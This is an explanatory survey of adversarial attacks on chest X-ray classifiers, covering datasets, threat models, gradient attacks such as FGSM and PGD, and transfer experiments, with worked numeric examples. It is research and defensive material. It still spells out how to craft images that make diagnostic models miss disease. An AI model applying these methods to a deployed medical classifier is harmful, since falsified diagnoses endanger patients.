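# Adversarial robustness of chest X-ray classifiers: attacks, purification and concept-based detection

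## Chest X-ray classifiers and the ways they can be attacked

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that estimates, for each disease on a fixed list, how likely a chest radiograph is to show it. Developers propose such programs for triage (choosing which images a radiologist should read first), screening, and ruling out disease. Current classifiers are deep neural networks trained on large collections of radiographs labeled with diagnoses.

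An adversarial attack deliberately alters an image so that the classifier gets the diagnosis wrong, although the correct diagnosis has not changed. Comparative evaluations have consistently found chest X-ray classifiers vulnerable, according to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), and some of the vulnerability remains after developers retrain the classifier to resist attacks. There is still fairly little research on the problem, and most of it concerns direct changes to the pixels.

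### From radiograph to diagnosis

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual size of a chest radiograph as 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, each holding one shade of grey. Little of that detail reaches the classifier. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, prepared a Boston hospital's images for public use by reducing the raw 16-bit values to 8 bits, which leaves 256 shades, and evening out the contrast. A standard classifier from the free software library behind *TorchXRayVision* (2021) works on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers, less than one per cent of the original six million.

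This classifier is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. Siddiqi and Javaid (2024), in *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, describe three main types of layer in such networks. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and record where each pattern appears, pooling layers condense that record, and fully connected layers turn it into scores. Many developers start with a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs and train it further on radiographs, which helps when medical images are scarce. Photographs have three colour channels, so Rajaraman, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Learning with Privileged Report Supervision for Generalizable Tuberculosis Detection*, copied each radiograph's grey channel to fill all three.

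TorchXRayVision's DenseNet outputs 18 scores, one per finding. For a sample image in the documentation, it gives 0.36 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), 0.72 for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and 0.90 for infiltration (a loose term for hazy patches). The scores do not sum to one because the network scores each finding separately, as a patient can have several at once.

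A probability becomes a diagnosis only when someone sets a threshold, and each disease needs its own. The library's developers look for the threshold t that maximises the true positive rate (the share of diseased images above it) minus the false positive rate (the share of healthy images above it). They then rescale the raw output p so that the threshold always lands at 0.5:

- p / (2t), if p is at most t
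- 1 − (1 − p) / (2(1 − t)), if p is larger

With t = 0.2, a raw output of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and a raw output of 0.6 becomes 0.75. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the images, so any measure that depends only on their order stays the same.

A hospital that wants to miss very little disease would set a classifier's threshold low enough to catch most of it. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) set thresholds so that each model caught 95 per cent of diseased images, and scored the models on 12 datasets from six countries. At that setting, even the best models correctly cleared only about 37 per cent of the images without the finding, and roughly four in five of the images they flagged were false alarms. The study involved no attacks, so any errors caused by an attack would add to these.

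### The datasets and their labels

Most public radiographs come from ordinary hospital care, and their labels come from software that searched the radiologists' reports for diseases. For ChestX-ray14, the most common dataset in this literature, Wang and colleagues combined two text-mining tools with their own rules for phrases such as "no evidence of". They tested the method for eight diseases against hand-annotated reports. About 90 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct, but only 74 per cent of those for infiltration were.

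In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a labeller that can also mark a finding as uncertain when the radiologist hedged in the report. It marked consolidation as uncertain more often (12.8 per cent of training studies) than as present (6.8 per cent). Johnson and colleagues ran that labeller and a second one over the MIMIC-CXR reports and marked the cases on which the two disagreed.

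In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27 per cent of the reports by hand, then trained a neural network on those labels to label the rest. They point out that a diagnosis such as pneumonia depends on symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the image, so it may be unrealistic to expect a program to match doctors from the image alone.

Attack studies often use two kinds of smaller dataset, one for pneumonia and the other for tuberculosis. In *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*, Kermany (2018) released a set of children's radiographs from Guangzhou, each labelled as pneumonia or normal. According to *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, two doctors labelled all of these images and a third checked the test set. Rajaraman and colleagues describe several tuberculosis datasets, the largest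 of which, TBX11K, has labels supported by microbiological tests.

| Dataset | Images | Origin | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | National Institutes of Health, USA | Software reading reports |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, USA | Software reading reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, USA | Two programs reading reports |
| PadChest | 160,868 | San Juan Hospital, Spain | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest |
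| Paediatric pneumonia | 5,856 | Guangzhou, China | Doctors |
| TBX11K | 11,200 | Nankai University, China | Microbiology; radiologists marked the signs of disease |
| Shenzhen | 662 | Shenzhen No. 3 People's Hospital, China | 336 tuberculosis, 326 normal |
| Montgomery | 138 | County screening programme, USA | 58 tuberculosis, 80 normal |

The size of a test set limits how small a difference in accuracy an experiment can measure. The paediatric test set has 624 images, so each one accounts for 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. In the Montgomery set, each image accounts for 0.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between defences could reflect only a few patients.

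### What counts as an adversarial example

A classifier C receives a radiograph x with correct label y. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an altered image x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted one if C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a wrong diagnosis that the attacker chose in advance.

That alone is too loose. The correct label of x′ must still be y: someone who paints out a collapsed lung has forged a healthy radiograph, and a classifier that calls the forgery healthy has made no mistake. To keep the label fixed, researchers usually require x′ to stay close to x. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) puts this as an upper bound ε on the distance between the two. The usual distance is the largest change to any one pixel:

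max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, over all pixels i

This ε is the perturbation budget. On an 8-bit image, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight grey levels. TorchXRayVision stores pixels between −1024 and 1024, so the same budget there is about 64 units.

Note that y is, in most of these experiments, whatever the labelling software took from the report. "Correct" means correct by that standard.

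Sensor noise, like an attack, changes many pixels slightly, but it isn't chosen to change the classifier's output. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, positive or negative but always of size w, and adds up the results. Noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε at random mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about εw√n. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel in the harmful direction and shift the total by εwn. For a 224 by 224 image, the attacker's shift is √50,176 = 224 times the typical shift from noise. Deep networks are more complicated, so this ratio doesn't predict theirs, but it suggests why a classifier can tolerate noise and still fail against an attack that changes each pixel by no more. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) accordingly rules out using results on random corruption as evidence about an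 attacker who adapts.

A new hospital or scanner also changes images, and can do serious harm without anyone intending it. Xu and colleagues found that the DenseNet's specificity, the share of disease-free images it clears, was 0.15 lower on hospital collections new to the model than on public benchmarks. Bustos and colleagues explain that the heart looks larger in a front-to-back radiograph than in the standard back-to-front view, so a network trained on few front-to-back images may report an enlarged heart. Nobody chose these images to make the classifier fail, but picking a view or contrast setting because it fools the classifier would be an attack.

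In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) distinguish poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training set, from evasion attacks, which target the finished classifier in use. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks and do not alter the classifier. A poisoner might instead edit old radiology reports so that the labelling software produces wrong labels for training the next model. A backdoor is a type of poisoning attack that takes effect only when an image contains a particular trigger. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing the success rates of backdoors with those of attacks on finished models, since they measure different risks.

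### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could properly refute the claim that the defence works. The choice of target specifies what the attacker wants, and the budget specifies what the attacker can do. What the attacker knows often determines the result of an attack on a defended classifier.

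In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights. For example, if a hospital tried out TorchXRayVision's DenseNet for triage, an intruder in its image archive could download the public weights and compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to make the diagnosis worse. This example is hypothetical, as the library carries a notice that it is not for medical use.

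Now the hospital secretly adds a program that cleans each image before classification. The intruder prepares images as before, but the attack is now grey-box because the intruder still has the right weights and doesn't know about the cleaning.

A second hospital buys a closed commercial service. A technician at an outside clinic can upload radiographs and see the probabilities, but not the weights. The technician can try two black-box attacks, either making many small changes to an image and watching the scores, or training a substitute model on CheXpert, attacking it, and hoping the altered images also fool the service.

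Finally, an engineer who installed the cleaning program at the first hospital leaves with a copy of the whole system. The engineer can then mount an adaptive attack by running cleaning and classification together and searching for images that still fool the classifier after cleaning. When the defence consists of retraining the classifier, white-box and adaptive attacks are largely the same, because anyone who has the classifier's weights also has the defence.

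Papers use these terms differently. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes the defences in white-box access, and *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (2024) counts adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack. Ghamizi and colleagues use "graybox" for an attacker who has only the target's dataset, which is much less than the intruder above has. A paper's label is therefore a poor guide to what its attacker had, and it is better to check the description of the experiment.

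The same defence can work very well against a grey-box attacker and fail badly against an adaptive one. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the hospital's diagnosis for an altered X-ray x′ is f(g(x′)). The grey-box attacker ignores g and looks for a change that makes f(x′) wrong, while the adaptive attacker looks for one that makes f(g(x′)) wrong.

As a toy example, let g replace each two-by-two block of pixels with its average. Suppose the grey-box attacker's best pattern against f alternates between +8 and −8 grey levels from one pixel to the next. The changes within each block add up to zero, so g removes the attack and accuracy returns to what it would be on the cleaned originals. The adaptive attacker has the same budget but gives all four pixels in a block the same sign, so the full eight-level change survives the averaging. Only the test against this adaptive attacker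 can show whether g gives real protection. Accuracy can drop to nearly zero if f also errs on these coarser patterns, but if it doesn't, g has helped by preventing the attacker from using the fine ones.

The true robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images for which no harmful change exists within that budget. An experiment can report only the share for which its own attack found no such change, and that share is at least as large. A high score may therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and an attack that ignores the defence is likely to be weak. *Towards Safe World Models* concludes that testing a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence.

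### Measuring the damage

Three measures recur in the literature. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance level. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the classifier errs, though the definition of an error varies between studies.

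The table below shows invented scores for eight radiographs and one disease, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), with a threshold of 0.50. The hiding attack lowers the scores of the four diseased images, and the raising attack increases those of the four healthy ones.

| Image | Pneumothorax | Score before attack | After hiding attack | After raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
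| A | yes | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| B | yes | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| C | yes | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| D | yes | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| E | no | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| F | no | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| G | no | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| H | no | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Before any attack, the classifier labels seven of the eight images correctly and misses D. The diseased image scores higher in all 16 pairings of a diseased image with a healthy one, so the AUROC is 1.00.

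The hiding attack pushes B and C below the threshold, so the classifier now misses three of the four patients with pneumothorax. AUROC stays at 1.00 because every diseased image still scores higher than every healthy one. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 would undo the attack, but the hospital fixed its threshold beforehand and has no reason to change it. Robust accuracy is 62.5 per cent over all eight images and 25 per cent over the four attacked images. The attack's success rate is 75 per cent if D counts, or 67 per cent if D is excluded because the classifier had already misclassified it before the attack.

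The raising attack has the opposite effect, lowering AUROC but not accuracy. No healthy image crosses 0.50, so the success rate is zero and accuracy stays at seven in eight. But D now scores below all four healthy images, so 4 of the 16 pairs are ranked wrongly and AUROC falls to 0.75. An attacker who changed all eight images and put every diseased one below every healthy one would reduce AUROC to 0, far worse than guessing.

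When a classifier has 18 outputs instead of one, researchers must also decide what counts as a correct prediction. Ghamizi and colleagues take the k findings that the classifier ranks highest and measure what fraction of them are also among the k highest in the true labels. They attacked six DenseNets, each trained on different data, by steering them towards diseases that rarely occur together. In one version of the experiment, the model trained on PadChest kept the highest AUROC of the six (0.78) but had the second-lowest robust accuracy for the single top finding (0.19 per cent).

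## White-box experiments: attackers who have the model's gradients

A white-box attacker computes gradients in almost the same way that developers do in training. Developers adjust the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, and can do this with any software that can train the classifier.

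### One step along the gradient

Write L(x, y) for the loss on a radiograph x with correct label y. If a disease is present and the classifier gives it probability p, the usual loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and rises as p falls. The gradient g is a list of slopes, one per pixel: gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. For a small change δ to the image,

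L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than the budget ε. Each pixel has its own term, so the attacker can deal with the pixels separately, brightening a pixel by the full ε where its slope is positive and darkening it by the full ε where its slope is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

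x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Pixels with tiny slopes move as far as the rest because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving one unchanged would not let the others move further. A last step clips any pixel that has left the valid brightness range.

A linear classifier shows how much this can achieve. Suppose its score s is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, with brightness from 0 to 1, and it turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. A diseased image scores 0.995, which gives a probability of 0.73. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM lowers the score by

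50,176 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 1.57

The new score is −0.58 and the probability is 0.36, so the classifier now misses the disease. The average pixel contributed about 0.00003 to the change. If all the weights are the same size, random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only 0.007, which changes the probability by at most about 0.001.

### Repeated steps and smallest changes

In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates:

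1. Start from the radiograph plus random noise within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is similar to PGD but has no random start. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10 each. The steps add up to twice the budget ε, which left room for a pixel's value to change direction during the attack.

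The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, replaces the loss with a margin. If z_y is the network's raw score for the correct class and z_j its score for any other class j, the margin is

f(x′) = max( z_y − max z_j, −κ ), over all j other than y

The margin f is positive while the correct class leads and negative once another class overtakes it. Once the wrong class leads by the constant κ, the attacker gains nothing from a larger lead. The original attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ) to find a change that is small overall but still causes an error, and c sets the balance between the two aims. Ma and colleagues used a version with a fixed per-pixel budget, which takes PGD steps that lower f. The margin helps against a very confident classifier because its slope lacks the factor 1 − p found in the slope of −log p. At a probability of 0.9999, that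 factor shrinks the slope of −log p to a ten-thousandth of the score's own slope.

DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the diagnosis changes. For a linear classifier with its threshold at s = 0, the shortest route runs along the weight vector w:

δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For a deep network, the attacker replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, makes this move, and repeats both steps from the new point until the label changes. With several classes, the attacker moves toward the closest boundary. If every weight in the worked example has size 0.001, DeepFool changes each pixel by about 5/255.

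FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change to each image, and the result is the share of images misclassified within that limit. DeepFool and the original Carlini-Wagner attack instead search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image. An accuracy of zero under DeepFool therefore means little without the size of the changes, since almost any classifier will fail if there is no limit on them.

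### The early experiments

The first of these experiments to attract wide attention appeared in a 2018 preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained on photographs, and trained it further to tell pneumothorax from "no finding" in ChestX-ray14. On clean test images it had an accuracy of 94.9 per cent and an AUROC of 0.937. After 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02 (about five grey levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1), both figures fell to zero, and the network's average confidence rose from 96 to 100 per cent.

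They also optimised one small visible patch over many radiographs, positions and rotations, so that pasting it almost anywhere on an image would cause an error. Accuracy again fell to zero. As a control, they pasted in natural patches made from the image the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. These left accuracy at 92.1 per cent but cut AUROC to 0.539, barely above chance. Accuracy can be that high with such a low AUROC only if nearly all the test images belong to one class, presumably the healthy one, so accuracy on this task is a poor guide to whether the model can recognise a pneumothorax.

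Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a wider range of attacks, ten in all. They trained two larger networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from scratch to separate diseased from healthy images in ChestX-ray14, and tested them on 200 radiographs. Accuracy without an attack was only 0.70 and 0.73. Each of the five gradient-based attacks, which included FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, reduced accuracy to 0.00 or 0.01.

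The attacks had no common budget. For each image, the software searched for the smallest change that would alter the label and stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold. This explains why the networks' confidence in their wrong answers was only about 0.50 to 0.55, compared with 100 per cent in Finlayson's work.

The other five attacks did not use gradients. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe them as almost unsuccessful, although Gaussian blur left accuracy between 0.03 and 0.06. A person could easily see the blur in most of those images, however. Changing a single pixel never worked. This fits the linear example, in which taking one average pixel from black to white shifts the score by only 0.001. Replacing the networks' max-pooling layers with average pooling made some of the weaker attacks harder but did not help against the gradient-based attacks. Max-pooling keeps only the strongest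 response in each small region.

Ma and colleagues used the same pneumothorax task and the same type of network as Finlayson, with much smaller budgets. At 1/255, FGSM left an accuracy of 1.9 per cent, and BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner left none at all. They also trained networks to recognise masses as a third class and nodules as a fourth. At 0.3/255 the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
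|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| FGSM | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| BIM | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

A budget of 0.3/255 is 0.3 of one grey level. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the whole change away, so these results apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded values directly into the network.

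Ma and colleagues showed that a tiny perturbation was enough to break their classifier, but their evidence doesn't firmly support their conclusion that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones. For natural images, they cite a typical requirement of more than 8/255. That figure comes from targeted attacks, where the attacker has to reach one chosen class out of many, while their own attacks counted any error, and with two classes an image can be misclassified in only one way. Their classifier was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 on clean images despite an accuracy of 94 per cent. A fair comparison between medical images and photographs would need the same number of classes, the same attack goal and classifiers that perform similarly well.

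Ma and colleagues' other main finding was that the altered images were easy to detect. They trained simple detectors on the values in the network's second-to-last layer, and the best of these separated attacked from clean chest X-rays with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for all four attacks. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised the others perfectly. But the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep its internal features looking normal. Ma and colleagues expected that someone could design attacks that did both. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, describe a later method that makes the features look normal and evades detection on X-rays and retinal photographs.

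### Attacks confined to the lesion

Ma and colleagues thought their attacks were conspicuous because the changes covered the whole image and drew the network's attention away from the diseased area. An obvious response is to change only that area. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, did this in three steps. A segmentation network outlines the lesion, a second network generates a pattern of changes, and a mask then deletes everything outside the outline. They trained the generator on a combined objective that rewards it for three things:

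- raising the classifier's loss
- altering the map of regions that most influence the diagnosis
- preserving local texture, which they measured by comparing each pixel with its eight neighbours

The LatAtk paper tests the method on skin and retinal images, but not on chest X-rays. Its comparisons measure how well an attack built on one network fools another, so they do not show how LatAtk performs with the target's own gradients. On the seven-class skin task, LatAtk attacks built on a VGG16 fooled a ResNet-50 in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for PGD. In the same comparison on retinal images, PGD succeeded in 93 per cent of cases and LatAtk in 90 per cent. The paper gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other papers.

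Applying the idea to radiographs would take some work. A segmentation network can learn the outline of a nodule, but an enlarged heart or diffuse haze through both lungs offers no small region to which an attacker could confine the changes. Changes inside a lesion are also the most likely to alter what a doctor would see there, which could make the original label wrong. Li and colleagues judged concealment by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images are, but *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* points out that such scores cannot establish that the diagnostic content has survived.

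### Why the classifiers are fragile

Finlayson and colleagues give the standard explanation from general computer vision, that deep networks contain many piecewise linear parts, so small changes add up much as in the worked example. Ma's figures allow a rough test of this. If a two-class model were exactly linear, a single FGSM step would be the best attack within the budget, and PGD could not improve on it. At 0.3/255, FGSM cut accuracy from 94 per cent to 16 per cent, and PGD cut it to below 1 per cent. A linear approximation therefore explains most of the failures, and the curvature of the loss surface explains the rest.

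Ma and colleagues favour a more specific cause. They argue that networks designed for photographs are oversized for simple medical tasks, and that training an oversized network on a simple task produces a steep loss surface. They did not vary the size of the network, however, so they never tested the first half of this argument. Their multi-class results sit awkwardly with it as well. Adding masses and nodules makes the task harder, so the same ResNet-50 should be less oversized and hold up better, yet its accuracy under attack was generally lower. (Extra classes also give the attacker more ways to cause an error, so this doesn't refute the argument.)

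Other evidence suggests that size isn't the main cause. Ashraf and colleagues cite research in which greater capacity improved resistance, and a comparison of five networks on X-rays in which ResNet-50 was less vulnerable than most of the others, including the smaller ResNet-18. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) evaluates compact models on several small medical datasets, including a version of the paediatric pneumonia set, and reports that they all performed much worse under both FGSM and PGD. Choosing a smaller network therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

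Saying that a model's output changes steeply with its input is close to restating that the model is fragile. For an attack with a budget of 1/255 to make a linear model miss a disease it had scored at 0.96, the model's mean absolute weight would have to be about 0.016, sixteen times that in the worked example. Ma and colleagues plotted the loss around a few medical images and found that it rose much faster than around photographs, which fits the tiny budgets their attacks needed. Why training produces such steep slopes remains unexplained.

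They also suggest that rich biological texture makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more sensitive pixels to exploit. Their maps do show large sensitive regions, but only for a handful of images. If texture were decisive, microscope slides of tissue should be among the easiest images to attack, but Ashraf and colleagues describe a PGD experiment in which such slides were less vulnerable than chest X-rays. Ma and colleagues observed that attention shifted away from the lesion after an attack, but this shift could just as well be a result of the attack's success as a reason for it.

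Another possible explanation is that medical images vary little. Radiographers position patients in standard ways, so Finlayson and colleagues note that an attack on a radiograph need not survive changes of angle or lighting, as an attack on a road sign must. This makes the attack easier but does not show that the network is more fragile. When Li and colleagues reduced their retinal and skin tasks to two classes each, LatAtk succeeded on average in 89 per cent of cases on the retinal images, which look much alike, and in 37 per cent on the more varied skin images. But the two sets also differ in the disease, the size of the lesions and the classifiers, so the gap cannot be attributed to variety alone.

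Training on photographs first isn't necessary for the vulnerability, since Asgari Taghanaki's networks had no such training and still failed. A shortage of training images doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the size of the training set made no difference to the attack's success in the PGD experiment that Ashraf and colleagues describe. The best-supported explanation is that many small changes add up, which applies to photographs as much as to radiographs. It is still unclear whether medical images have an additional weakness of their own.

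### Newer architectures

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) summarises studies of natural images in which FGSM and PGD needed larger distortions to fool transformers than convolutional networks. The advantage shrank when the convolutional networks had similar training. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a stricter 2021 comparison, in which Bai and colleagues matched a transformer and a ResNet-50 for size, training settings and image augmentation. The two were equally vulnerable to PGD and a stronger suite of attacks. Much of the transformer's apparent benefit seems to have come from its training.

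The medical results are consistent with this, though the evidence is more limited. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, the compact transformer ZACH-ViT ranked first on average under FGSM and second under PGD, behind a non-transformer model. On the pneumonia images, that model did best under FGSM. These rankings compare models that had all lost much of their accuracy.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) appears to find a large difference in the opposite direction. On CheXpert, its white-box attacks succeeded in 79.6 per cent of cases against four convolutional networks and in 100 per cent against three transformers. But the networks had been trained on photographs and never on medical images, so they would misclassify many images without any attack, and the study counted every misclassified image as a success. This may be why the success rate for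 the convolutional networks, across all four datasets, stayed between 93 and 94 per cent when the attack budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether transformers give safer diagnoses.

Newer convolutional networks have done no better than older ones. In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained SE-ResNet-154, a 154-layer network, to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays from Indiana University. The image model's F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was zero after ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03.

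Mozhegova and colleagues then combined the image model with a language model that read text about the same patient. In one version, a trained final layer weighed the two models' separate predictions, and the same attack lowered F1 only from 93.73 to 92.25 per cent. But the text included the findings and impression sections of the radiologist's report, so the system could fall back on a doctor's reading of the image under attack. A classifier meant to read radiographs before a doctor does would have no such report. Another version simply added the two models' scores, and the same attack cut its F1 from 91.88 to 14.65 per cent. When the attacker could also replace words in the report with synonyms, the F1 of the version with the trained layer fell to 31.34 per cent.

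The closest evidence on large foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, comes from tests in which models answer questions about medical images. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that vision-language models with standard medical fine-tuning fell to an overall accuracy of about 25 to 26 per cent under PGD, across eight types of image including X-rays. Because this task differs from scoring a fixed list of chest diseases, the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it does show that scale and broad training had not made these models robust to PGD.

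Architecture can therefore change which model does best and how large a budget the attacker needs. But in these experiments, no architecture kept an undefended image-only classifier reliable against a strong white-box attack.

### Worst cases and likely events

A successful white-box attack produces an image, within the stated budget, that the classifier gets wrong. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that no such image exists, even if the attacker had the gradients. Ashraf and colleagues describe an experiment on paediatric pneumonia in which accuracy under PGD fell steeply as the budget grew to 0.009 and then levelled off, never going below 33 per cent. Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows, because with a large enough budget an attacker could replace the radiograph altogether. A plateau like this probably means that the search got stuck.

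An accuracy of zero under attack does not measure how often attacks will happen in a hospital. An attacker would need the model's weights, a way to alter images before they reach the classifier, and a reason to do it. Finlayson and colleagues offer possible reasons, such as a drug company altering chest scans so that software judging a clinical trial reports smaller tumours, but they present these as hypothetical. Ma and colleagues add that imperceptible changes should have very little effect on the diagnosis when a medical expert also examines the image. The changes also need not resemble anything a scanner would produce. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* argues that limiting the change to each pixel does not guarantee a clinically plausible image, which is one motive for the attacks through generative models that later experiments use.

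Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, separate the worst case from the likely one formally. Worst-case robustness depends on the most damaging change δ within the budget. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the classifier stays correct when δ is random:

R(x, ε) = P( C(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from a stated distribution within the budget

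The linear example shows that worst-case and probabilistic robustness can differ greatly. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM flips the diagnosis, so the model is not robust in the worst case. Random noise would have to shift the score by 0.995 to flip it, about 140 times the typical shift of 0.007, so the model's probabilistic robustness to such noise is practically one.

Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of perturbations being tested, and ordinary imaging faults are not independent noise on each pixel. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on microscope slides of bowel tissue. Its clean accuracy was 90.68 per cent, but its probabilistic robustness under random motion blur was 40.20 per cent. A white-box experiment would not have measured how likely that kind of failure was.

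## Black-box experiments: transferred, universal and query-based attacks

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides black-box attacks into transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute model, and query attacks, which rely on the target model's outputs. Either method can also produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most images the attacker adds it to.

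Very few researchers have designed black-box attacks specifically for medical images, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023). Most of the experiments below adapt methods developed for photographs.

### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack on a chest X-ray classifier has three steps:

1. Train a substitute for the same task, for example on ChestX-ray14.
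2. Run FGSM or PGD on the substitute.
3. Send the altered radiograph to the target.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows why a transferred attack can work. With the target's own weights and a budget of 8/255, FGSM lowered the score by 1.57. Suppose all the weights are the same size, and the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 60 per cent of the pixels. The changes to the other 40 per cent then raise the score, so the net drop is (0.6 − 0.4) × 1.57 ≈ 0.31. That is over 40 times the typical effect of random noise, but too little to hide the disease. Hiding it would require the signs to agree for about 82 per cent of the pixels.

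The most informative transfer experiment on radiographs is by Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on ChestX-ray14 and used each as both substitute and target. The perturbation budget was about 2.5 grey levels, which was subtle but visible on radiographs. Without an attack, the mean AUROC was 0.78 for networks pretrained on photographs and 0.75 for those trained from scratch. The table gives the target's AUROC under attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

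| Training of substitute and target | Same architecture | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs first, then the same radiographs | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| From scratch, same radiographs | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| From scratch, radiographs of different patients | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| As above, with half as many for the substitute | 0.59 | 0.69 |

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which left the AUROC at 0.75. The attack's effect therefore depended on the perturbation's pattern, not just its size.

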